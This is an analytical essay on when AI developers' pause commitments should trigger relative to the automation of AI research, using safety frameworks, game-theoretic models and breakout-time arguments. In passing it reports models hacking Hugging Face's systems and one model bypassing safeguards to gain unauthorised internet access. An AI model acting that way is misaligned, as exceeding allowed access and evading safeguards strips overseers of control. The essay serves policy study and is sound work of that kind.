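# Timing AI pause commitments to take effect before AI research is automated

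## Pause commitments and research automation

A pause commitment is an AI developer's promise to stop some part of its work once a stated condition holds, for example to stop developing a model once it can help people build weapons. Developers usually make such promises inside a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published detailed frameworks by 2024. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Over the same years, AI systems took on a growing share of the work of developing new ones, a trend known as research automation. A developer whose own models speed up its research may give up more when it pauses.

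Most frameworks remain voluntary, but laws now back some of them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the main cases. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with binding parts of the EU's AI Act. The American laws require developers to describe how they test for dangerous capabilities and what precautions they will take, but developers largely decide whether those precautions include a pause.

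### How an if-then commitment works

The promises in these frameworks tend to follow the form set out in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development as needed to prepare them. The condition after the "if" is the trigger.

The primer's worked example is a model's ability to guide a malicious person through producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon, with a substantial chance of success. This is roughly the help an expert adviser on call could give.

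Next, the developer needs a test for the capability. Evaluators can't test directly by giving novices the model and seeing whether they manage to make the weapon, so they use approximations, such as laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen or, far more often, sets of questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions is probably a long way from having the capability, but passing them doesn't establish that it does. Results can also mislead because a model may do better with skilful prompting or more tools, or may do well only because its training data included similar questions.

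The developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from extracting the advice. It must also guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) well enough that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot do this should not deploy or even store the model until it can. In practice, that probably means pausing further development when warning signs appear, before the model has the capability itself.

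For this reason, some commitments include a buffer. The developer sets the trigger at a test result that suggests the capability is near, which gives it time to finish the safeguards. Such a trigger is early relative to the danger, but not necessarily relative to research automation. It can come well before AI is able to give useful advice on weapons and still come long after AI has begun to speed up the developer's research.

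It also matters whether a commitment primarily requires safeguards or a pause. In the Carnegie Endowment's version, the developer must put the safeguards in place and has to pause only if they aren't ready in time. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a stricter wording, under which development or deployment must halt as soon as a model has the capability and may resume only when the safeguards exist. Company policies have also differed. OpenAI's original framework barred further development of any model that still rated above "high" on its risk scale after safeguards. Google DeepMind's let the company either put work on hold or adopt "additional protocols". Anthropic promised to pause as needed to keep its commitments, but withdrew that promise in 2026.

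### What a pause can cover

Developers build a model in stages, and a pause can apply to any of them. The model is first pretrained, which means it learns to predict a very large body of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scores well. The developer may then use the model internally, including for research on the next model, and may release it to the public.

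Each kind of stoppage occurred in 2026. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), reported that the company had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Ghaffary (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, described this as a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. Such a stoppage does not necessarily mean that a developer has kept a conditional promise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described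 the pretraining delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident.

Internal use is the stage that matters most for research automation. A company that withholds a model from the public can still use it to write code and run experiments for the next model, so a pause on release alone may not slow research. A halt to pretraining has a similar gap, because staff and models can keep improving the methods for the next training run.

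In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period after a new frontier model finishes training, during which the company will not use the model to improve the capabilities of future models. According to the Spanish-language news report *Anthropic pone un límite al uso de IA* (2026), once Anthropic judges internal use safe, it may still use the model during those days for safety tests and work on alignment, the fit between a model's behaviour and its intended limits. Amodei recommended that a law start with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Mathur (2026), in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, summarises his wider proposal, which would let regulators block internal training and internal deployment as well as commercial release.

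All these pauses were unilateral, meaning that one developer stopped while its rivals were free to continue. In a coordinated pause, several developers stop under the same conditions. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* treats this difference as decisive. One laboratory can begin a unilateral pause at once, but the main effect is to change who is in front. A coordinated pause would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree on what starts it, what ends it and who adjudicates. Each laboratory would also have to be able to check that the others had stopped, which is difficult because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

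Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who calls such a slowdown "literally impossible" and doubts that Anthropic sincerely wants one. He may be too sure, but nobody has yet built the means of verification that a coordinated pause would need. An ordinary safety framework binds only the company that wrote it. Even six weeks can matter to that company, since Mathur reports Amodei as saying that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

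### Degrees of research automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into finding research ideas and choosing among them, designing experiments (which includes much of the coding), running the experiments, and analysing the results. AI can take over one of these activities long before another, so asking how much of the work AI does, and under how much supervision, is more useful than looking for a single date of automation.

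At the lower end, AI assists with code. Anthropic dates this stage at the company to between 2023 and 2025, when staff copied short snippets from a chatbot. The coding agents that came next could write and edit whole files. Further along the range, AI runs experiments while people supervise. In April 2026, Anthropic published a trial in which agents built on its Claude models worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

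The agents in that trial designed every experiment themselves, which goes well beyond assistance. But humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

The far end of the range is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. It is "full" if no human takes part.

The research organisation Epoch AI has turned this range into a scale, explained in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI performs large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Using internal records such as Slack messages, Anthropic rated 26 per cent of its own AI research and development at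 AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none of the work it measured had reached AL5. At the end of November, Amodei still held that models could not build their successors without human intervention, though he thought they might be "capable of it in the near future".

By late 2026 at least one leading developer, Anthropic, had moved well beyond using AI to assist with code but, by its own account, had not reached full recursive self-improvement. How far beyond is hard to say, because the company graded its own work on a prototype index. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), judged the existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting the trend, and noted that nearly all of it depended on patchy, voluntary releases by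 companies. Anthropic's index adds useful evidence, but the company also released it voluntarily.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

The share of work that AI does is not a measure of speed. Even a reliable figure for speed needs a label showing whether it measures one researcher's productivity, the pace of a whole laboratory or the rate at which AI capabilities improve, because a large gain in productivity can lead to a much smaller gain in the rate of improvement.

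Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. There is reason to discount such polls further. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that a survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing and partly because people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

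In a note of July, METR (2026) worked out what the eightfold rise in code might mean for a researcher's total output. Suppose that before AI she spent half her time coding. The Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard tool in economics, raises each input to a power equal to its share of the work and multiplies the results. Eight times as much code, with everything else unchanged, then gives:

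8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times the output

If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the result falls to between about 2.3 and 2.7. It falls further if the new code is merely wordier than the old. The calculation leaves out any help AI gives with tasks other than coding, which would raise the result.

A laboratory full of such researchers speeds up by less than 2.8 times, because the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole, a rule known as Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into this when human review of code became a bottleneck, and its staff now produce more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Computing power may be a harder limit. An experiment that needs a thousand chips for a week will need them whoever writes the code, unless someone finds a more efficient way to run it. Chan and colleagues list compute bottlenecks, along with the difficulty of fitting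 AI into real workflows, among the factors that could reduce any acceleration.

Capability progress also depends on growth in the hardware used to train models, and faster research does little in the short run to speed up the building of chips or power stations. For this reason, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* treats the acceleration of research labour, of software progress and of overall AI progress as three separate quantities.

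Some arithmetic shows how much can go missing. The shares here are illustrative and come from no study. Give every researcher the 2.8-fold gain, and let the laboratory's research depend equally on their work and on a fixed supply of computing power. Research then runs √2.8 ≈ 1.67 times as fast. Now let better methods account for half of capability progress and larger hardware, growing at its old rate, for the other half:

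0.5 × 1.67 + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 1.3

An eightfold increase in code has made capability progress about a third faster. This figure would be higher if computing power played a smaller role. It also describes only one moment, and the gain can grow with each generation if improved models speed up the research that produces their successors. That growth can begin before research is fully automated. METR criticised the earlier Anthropic report for missing the possibility of substantial acceleration before that point.

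It is no safer to infer from faster capability gains that AI is automating research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability, tested how well each curve predicted unseen data, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Human researchers could have made that change of method without AI's help. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks that AI makes researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain the jump in capability that came with Mythos. "Research acceleration" here means the factor by which AI capabilities improve faster than in a stated earlier period, whatever the cause. METR estimates this factor at 1.9 for Anthropic's models since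 October 2025, but how much AI itself contributed is still uncertain.

If AI speeds up AI research before a developer's trigger for pausing is met, pausing may by then require a far greater sacrifice than when the developer made the commitment. This may be a reason to tie pause commitments to early signs of research automation instead of to dangerous capabilities that are likely to appear later.

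## The argument for an early trigger

Nobody seems to have published the argument for an early trigger in full. Parts of it appear in essays by AI executives, in game theory and in proposals for a pause treaty. Together they give five premises:

1. Research automation sharply raises the cost of pausing, meaning what a developer expects to lose in lead, revenue and influence.
2. Developers abandon commitments that become too costly.
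3. The triggers in present safety frameworks come after that rise in cost.
4. Evaluators can detect early signs of research automation in time to act on them.
5. A pause at that point is worth having.

If all five are true, anyone who wants a pause to happen should attach it to an early trigger, one that models meet before AI substantially speeds up AI research. Developers might still break such a commitment, but they would be more likely to keep it than one with a late trigger. They need not drop their triggers for weapons advice or hacking, since a framework can contain both kinds.

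Several writers have defended parts of this argument. Amodei (2026) makes a case for pausing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that companies rarely do so alone because each week that one holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. Martin also thinks, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

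None of these writers focuses mainly on the timing of a written commitment. Brakel (2026) comes closer in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, because he wants limits on recursive self-improvement at once, without waiting for a dangerous capability. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic's position in June was that laboratories should prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin to build their own successors. That condition concerns research automation, but it could be met late, since AI may greatly speed up research while people still do part of the work.

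### If a premise is false

Automating AI research could make pausing much harder, because a developer that pauses for a month falls further behind when its rivals' research runs faster. How much harder depends on how much automation speeds up that research. If the difference were small, a late trigger would be about as easy to honour as an early one, and developers could choose the moment when a pause would do the most good.

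Developers may have to give up much more to pause later, but late triggers would still hold if they kept their word anyway. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause is a reason not to count on this, though one company's decision is weak evidence of what the others would do.

The claim about present triggers could be wrong in two ways. Models may reach the weapons capabilities named in today's frameworks before AI speeds up research much, in which case the existing triggers are already early and nobody needs new ones. Or research may already have sped up so much that an early trigger is no longer available. The acceleration that METR estimates for Anthropic's models makes this a serious possibility, even if AI caused only part of that acceleration. A developer in that position can still choose an earlier trigger over a later one, but it would already give up more by pausing than it would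 have before the speedup.

If automation has no detectable signs, a developer can't make a pause conditional on it. The developer could still pause on fixed dates or after every new model. Anthropic's waiting period works this way, and it can start without anyone measuring how much research a model can do.

An early pause can be the better choice even if it would prevent less harm than a late one, because the developer is more likely to carry it out. In an invented example, a late pause would prevent 100 units of harm but has a 10 per cent chance of happening, so its expected benefit is 10 units. An early pause would prevent only 30 units but has a 60 per cent chance, so its expected benefit is 18. At those odds, the early pause has the higher expected benefit as long as it would prevent more than a sixth of the harm that the late one would. If it would prevent none, perhaps because researchers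 can't yet tell what they need to fix, its expected benefit is zero however likely the developer is to comply.

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* presents a more hostile view of pausing. Its author advocated a pause before a conversation with antra, a contributor to the group Anima Labs, and was warier afterwards. Antra expects the politics of a pause to make ending it "virtually impossible", and thinks that rational actors will foresee this, which would give them a reason to resist a pause from the start. The objection is strong against a long pause under government control, but much weaker against a company that stops for a few weeks under its own rules, since that company can start again when it likes. But this freedom also means that it may start again too soon.

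### Three dates

A call for developers to "bind themselves early" could refer to when they make the promise, when the trigger condition is met, or when they have to pause. A commitment can easily be early in one of these senses and late in the others.

Suppose a developer promises in 2024 to stop training once a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. AI begins to speed up the developer's research substantially in 2026, and a model reaches that capability in 2027. The developer made the promise well before automation, but has to decide in 2027 whether to honour it. Signing three years earlier did not reduce what the developer would give up by pausing in 2027. It may have made things slightly worse, because the people who signed had no good way of knowing how much they were agreeing to give up.

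With an early trigger, the developer instead promises to stop once AI completes a quarter of its research tasks with little supervision. This happens at the start of 2026, when stopping still requires a fairly small sacrifice, so the developer stops. But the commitment allows training to resume only when certain safeguards exist, and these take two years to build. By 2027, AI is doing most of the research at rival companies. The developer now faces much the same choice as it would have under the late trigger, and faces it again every month. An early trigger makes a pause more likely to begin, but whether the developer finishes it depends on how the sacrifice changes during the pause.

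Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who lagged were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's previous choice. A player in a laboratory game has far less at stake than an AI company, and the finding concerns safety choices in general rather than broken promises. But a developer that pauses alone puts itself in the lagging player's position, and it falls further behind the longer it pauses.

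A trigger can also be early for one developer but late for the industry, because developers usually write triggers in terms of their own models. If a rival has already automated much of its research, a developer may have a lot to lose by pausing by the time its own models first show signs of automating research.

Stopping early may at least shorten the pause. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI, from a full stop to a top speed. Meanwhile a safety threshold, which stands for things like progress in alignment research, rises at a fixed and slower rate. There is no risk of disaster as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it the risk is positive, and it persists during a pause, because the firms still have the models they have already built. A firm that has gone too far must therefore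 wait for safety to catch up:

length of the wait = distance above the threshold ÷ speed of safety progress

Suppose, for illustration, that safety progresses at 0.4 times the firms' top speed. A firm that stops half a year's progress above the threshold must then wait 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25 years, while a firm that stops a full year's progress above it must wait 2.5 years. More of the longer pause is likely to fall in a period of fast, automated research.

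A short, fixed-length pause avoids much of the difficulty because it ends before the burden of pausing can change much. Anthropic's two-week waiting period is an example. But two weeks is very little time to fix a serious fault, and Amodei has said the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times. If it grows to several months, the temptation to cut it short will also grow.

### When a developer keeps its promise

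A developer that weighs costs and benefits will keep its promise at a given moment if:

harm avoided + penalty for breaking the promise ≥ cost of pausing

All three quantities are the developer's own estimates at the time of the decision. Harm avoided covers only the harm this pause would prevent, weighted by how much the developer cares about it. If rivals would build the same dangerous model a month later, pausing alone prevents little harm. The penalty includes lost trust, the departure of staff who joined because of the promise, and any fines the law imposes.

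Suppose a developer puts the harm avoided by pausing at 30 and the penalty for breaking its promise to pause at 20, in arbitrary units. If it would lose 40 by pausing, it keeps its promise, because the harm and the penalty total 50. Automation then raises the loss from pausing to 90, which exceeds that total, so the developer continues training.

Raising the penalty to 60 would restore compliance, though only just, since 30 + 60 = 90. So would raising the harm avoided to 70, since 70 + 20 = 90, or raising both, for example to 50 for harm avoided and 40 for the penalty. The developer originally had a margin of 10, and the cost then rose by 50, so harm avoided and penalty together had to rise by at least 40 for the developer to keep its promise.

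A rise in cost is therefore not enough to support the argument. If the penalty stays fixed, the cost has to rise by more than the danger the developer perceives, and the difference has to exceed the initial margin. Research automation could easily raise both the cost and the perceived danger. A model that can do most of a laboratory's research may also be harder to supervise, and the people who work with it every day are well placed to notice.

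OpenAI's pause in September shows how perceived danger can outweigh competitive harm. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the company stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models after one of them bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, and later said the pause had hurt it competitively. Such an incident can suddenly raise the estimate of harm, but relying on one to prompt a pause is risky, because automation may make pausing a greater sacrifice without any incident to raise the perceived danger.

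Outsiders have little idea what value a developer would assign to the harm. Amodei has claimed that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes does not. Both descriptions fit the kind of developer the example assumes, one whose concern about harm is real but limited.

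Fudenberg and Koh's model gives a more precise version of the comparison. Their firms care only about profit, and a disaster matters to them because it permanently ends the profits of both. If the firms stay level and race at top speed, their profits grow quickly. If they pace themselves along the safety threshold, profits grow more slowly but the risk is zero. Starting level at the threshold, they do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together if:

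λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Here λ is the risk of racing, as a constant rate of disaster, and g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed. α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing.

Suppose profits grow by 10 per cent a year under racing, and let g be 0.4 again. Profits then grow by 4 per cent a year under pacing, so the annual risk of disaster must be at least 6 per cent for pacing to be worthwhile. The model doesn't include research automation, but it can be extended to do so. If automation doubled the firms' top speed without speeding up safety research, the minimum risk would rise from 6 to 20 − 4 = 16 per cent. If safety research also doubled in speed, the minimum would be 20 − 8 = 12 per cent. Faster research therefore makes pacing harder to justify unless the risk rises too. In this model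 it probably would, because the firms would move further ahead of safety in each year of racing.

Even when both firms would rather pace together, neither can be sure that the other will. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low. At intermediate levels both racing and pacing are stable, so a firm's choice depends on what it expects of its rival. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the risk is high. Firms that also counted the damage to everyone else would find pacing easier to sustain. In the intermediate range, evidence that a rival is keeping its promise could matter as much to a firm as a larger penalty.

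### Time inconsistency and commitment

Economists have long studied plans that people make sincerely but no longer want to carry out when the time comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the standard account, and one of its examples is a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams and levees. If people believed the announcement, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses are built, protecting them will be the government's best option, so they build, and the government pays for the dams.

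Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if each period's choice is the best one available, given the decisions people have already made and given that later choices will follow the same rule. The government in the example behaves consistently and ends up with the worse outcome. This happens because what people expect the government to do later affects what they do now, and by the time it acts, they have already made their decisions. The problem arises even if the government considers the whole future each time it chooses.

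The mathematics isolates this effect. In a model with two periods, a government that can bind itself in advance takes account of a term that a government deciding in the second period ignores:

∂X₁/∂π₂ × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁)

The first factor is how much the later policy, π₂, influences people's earlier decisions, x₁. The bracketed factor is how much those decisions affect social welfare, S, both directly and through people's later decisions, x₂. If either factor is zero, there is no inconsistency, because the plan that was best in advance is still best when the time comes.

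A developer may benefit from a promise to pause long before it has to keep it. In the essay that Zvi discusses, Amodei recalls that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. A promise to pause might also persuade a legislator that a law is unnecessary. Once the recruits have arrived and the legislative session is over, the developer has had much of the benefit. Kydland and Prescott's paper describes the same problem with patents. After the inventor has done the work, the efficient policy is to withdraw the protection that encouraged it.

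The analogy fails because what changes before the promise falls due is different in the two cases. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) stresses that the theory's result does not come from conflicting aims between the government and its citizens, or from the government's freedom to react to unforeseen shocks. A developer's reasons for breaking a promise to pause may come from both. Its interests differ from the public's because it bears the lost revenue itself, while most of the avoided harm would have fallen on other people. The rise in the cost of pausing is also a change in circumstances, which the developer may or may not have expected. It could break its promise for these reasons even if nobody had relied on it.

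The theory also gives less support to binding promises here than it does in economics. In Kydland and Prescott's setting, a government that can commit itself achieves a better outcome by its own standards. A binding promise to pause isn't guaranteed to do the same. If stopping would give the lead to a much less careful developer, breaking the promise might be better for the public as well as for the developer that made it. The theory does suggest that people who expect a developer to have more to give up by pausing later will discount a late trigger from the day the developer announces it.

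Economists' usual remedy is some form of commitment. The classic treatment, Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), describes the essence of the tactic as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away, and a seller who knows this has to accept $16,000.

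The forfeit is the penalty in the compliance condition, and it works only while it exceeds the gain from breaking the promise. If the house had unexpectedly become worth $25,000 to the buyer, he could pay $18,000, lose the bet and still come out $2,000 ahead. Research automation may likewise raise the gain from breaking a promise to pause until the same penalty is no longer enough.

Schelling lists other weaknesses that a safety framework may share. A third party can release the buyer from the bet, and a developer that wrote its own framework can usually amend it. Reputation can serve as the forfeit only if the public can see both the promise and the outcome, which is difficult when the promise concerns how the company uses a model internally. Someone who wants to back out will also look for a way to reinterpret the commitment, and vague limits make that easy. Rodriguez gives an example of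 a promise with a built-in exit. Since 2025, OpenAI has said in its framework that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

The analogy is also limited because many of Schelling's commitments are threats, and a threat that works never has to be carried out. The buyer in his example likewise expects never to pay the forfeit. But most of the value of a promise to pause comes from the pause itself, so the developer has to accept the full losses from pausing when the trigger comes.

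Schelling's advice on designing threats nevertheless supports an early trigger. He recommends attaching a penalty to visible preparatory acts, such as carrying weapons rather than using them, and dividing a large threat into a series of small ones. Each threat is then small enough to carry out, and carrying out the first few makes the rest believable. For AI, this would mean several short pauses at successive signs of research automation instead of one pause at the end that required a very large sacrifice. A developer that had kept its early commitments would have a reputation to lose. Others would also learn whether a developer kept its promises while the stakes were still fairly low.

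### Breakout time

A separate argument for stopping early concerns the time available to catch a violator. It borrows an idea from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. That interval is called the breakout time. For AI, it would be the time a skilled and well-funded team needs to get from the most capable models a pause permits to gravely dangerous ones.

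A higher limit on capability leaves less breakout time because a violator starts closer to dangerous capability and has better AI to help it get there. Suppose that a score of 100 represents dangerous capability, and that a violator would need ten months to get from 60 to 80 but only four months to get from 80 to 100, because its models speed up the research. The breakout time is then 14 months if the pause permits models up to 60, but only four months if it permits models up to 80.

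Now suppose inspectors need two months to notice a violation and governments need another six to stop it. Only the limit of 60 leaves enough time, even though a model at 80 is not itself dangerous. If progress were a steady two points a month, the breakout times would be 20 and 10 months, and both limits would be safe. These figures are invented, but they show why a rule based only on whether permitted models are dangerous can set the limit too high.

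Having half the uranium for a bomb does not help anyone enrich the other half, whereas progress in AI can speed up further progress. This makes breakout times for AI harder to estimate and is a reason to leave a wide margin. Governments could also lengthen the breakout time by limiting how many chips any one organisation may hold, which would slow a violator from any starting point. If somebody published a much more efficient training method, the breakout time would shrink, and the limit on capability might have to come down.

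This argument would apply even if every signatory meant to comply and the only concern was a single cheat, so it does not depend on developers abandoning burdensome promises. It does require a coordinated pause with rules that others can break. A company that pauses alone has no violators to catch, although it might ask a similar question about how soon a rival could build the dangerous model in its absence.

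The two arguments reinforce each other when developers can hide what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model so that a firm's internal capabilities become visible only after a delay. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. A short breakout time would add to the fear of cheating, and a developer that expects its rivals to cheat will expect to lose more by pausing.

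In the conversation in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, antra informally estimates that regulators could prevent defection in AI training for at most three to four years, and probably less, because the rewards are so large and so much computing power is already untracked. Antra gives no calculation for this. If the estimate is roughly right, a pause of several months could still work, but one meant to last a decade would fail wherever the limit was set.

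The breakout argument can also lead to a more drastic conclusion than an early trigger. Some of its supporters want a breakout time of at least two to three years and believe that full recursive self-improvement is only one or two years away. On those assumptions, existing models already exceed the limit, and developers would have to delete some of them.

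## How research automation changes the cost of a pause

A developer that pauses for a month before its research is automated also reaches automation a month late. From then on, it is behind by a month of progress at the new, faster pace. The first premise of the argument for an early trigger leaves out this effect. It rests on a simpler comparison, in which tripling the speed of a developer's research seems to triple the progress lost in each month of pausing.

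### A lead lost early or late

In an invented example, one developer is four months ahead of its only rival, and both improve their models at the same steady pace. Once a developer's models reach a certain level, they do enough of its research to triple its pace. Month 0 is when the leader would reach this level, and progress is measured from there in months at the old pace.

Without a pause, the rival needs another four months to reach the level. In that time, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in 12 months, so its lead grows from 4 to 12 months of progress at the old pace. The rival then speeds up too, and the gap stays at 12. In calendar time, the lead is four months throughout, because the rival is always where the leader was four months earlier.

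Now suppose the leader pauses for four months on reaching the automation level. The rival catches up, both accelerate together, and the leader loses a lead that would have grown to 12 months of progress. A four-month pause a year earlier would have the same result, even though the leader is only four months of progress ahead at that point. The rival would still catch up, so both developers would reach the automation level on the same day and the leader would never gain the 12-month lead.

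| | Leader's progress by month 8 | Rival's progress by month 8 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Four-month pause at the automation level | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Four-month pause a year earlier | 12 | 12 | 0 |

A longer pause, of eight months, leaves the leader 12 months of progress behind its rival, whether the pause starts at the automation level or a year before.

The result doesn't depend on the pace tripling. Let x be the level of a developer's models, and suppose that its rate of progress depends only on that level:

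dx/dt = f(x)

A pause of length d then delays everything the developer does afterwards by d. At any later date T, it has lost

x(T) − x(T − d)

where x(T) is the level it would have reached without stopping. The date of the pause is not in the formula. An early pause may even cost slightly more in total, because it also delays whatever the developer would have sold in the meantime.

A developer with foresight would therefore count the loss of 12 months' progress when deciding whether to pause early. It might discount the loss because it is a year away, but a rate of 10 per cent a year would only reduce it to about 10.9 months. A short-sighted developer that looked only at its present lead would expect to lose four months. It would find the early pause easier to accept, but only because it had underestimated the loss.

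### When a later pause does cost more

The example assumes that a developer's pace depends only on its own level. Before automation, progress also depends on chips and staff, and a developer can keep acquiring both while its training runs are on hold. According to estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and staff at the leading laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year. At those rates, a developer that paused for four months would come back with nearly half as many chips again and at least a quarter more staff. It could then recover some of the lost progress by training a larger model than it could have before the pause.

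How much it could make up depends on how much of its progress comes from hardware. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, guessed in a September 2023 talk at Anthropic that better software had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years. He counted every source of progress except more computing power as software. Suppose, then, that half of the leader's original pace comes from chips and half from its own research, and that a pause stops only the research.

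A four-month pause before automation makes this developer reach the automation level two months late. From then on, chips still contribute half a month of progress each month, but research contributes two and a half, so the two-month delay leaves the developer six months of progress behind where it would have been. A four-month pause at the automation level instead loses 4 × 2.5 = 10 months of progress, about two-thirds more than the early pause. If chips had driven all the early progress, the early pause would have caused no lasting setback.

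One early delay at Anthropic fits this pattern. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei recalled that the company held back the first version of Claude for about six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and said that this had "real commercial consequences". Anthropic still became one of the leading developers. It had time to raise money, hire people and buy computing power before its models could do much of its research. This is weak evidence, because it is only one company and the delay applied to a release, not to research.

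After automation, a developer's progress depends more on its own models, and it can't build better ones during a pause. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, describes how more computing power allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and how this loop tightens as models take over the experiments. But hardware may still matter a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if the developer has enough computing power to use them. In that case, a developer could use a pause to add the computing power its algorithms need, and lose relatively little even after automation.

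How much a developer gives up in a pause also depends on what the pause covers. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments. A halt to final training runs alone would let most of that research continue, so at any date a developer would give up less than if the pause covered experiments too.

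Uncertainty can also make a late pause more costly. A developer deciding early doesn't know whether automation will speed up its research at all. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 8 per cent. If a four-month pause costs 12 months of progress with a tripling and 4 without one, a developer that agreed with the experts would expect to lose

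0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.6 months

and one that agreed with the superforecasters about 4.6. If the tripling then happens, the expected loss jumps to 12. If the developer learns that it won't happen, the expected loss falls to 4, so the average cost does not rise. But developers expect to meet a late trigger only after automation, so they will mostly face it in the case where pausing costs 12. An early trigger asks the developer to decide while it still thinks that the cost will probably be low.

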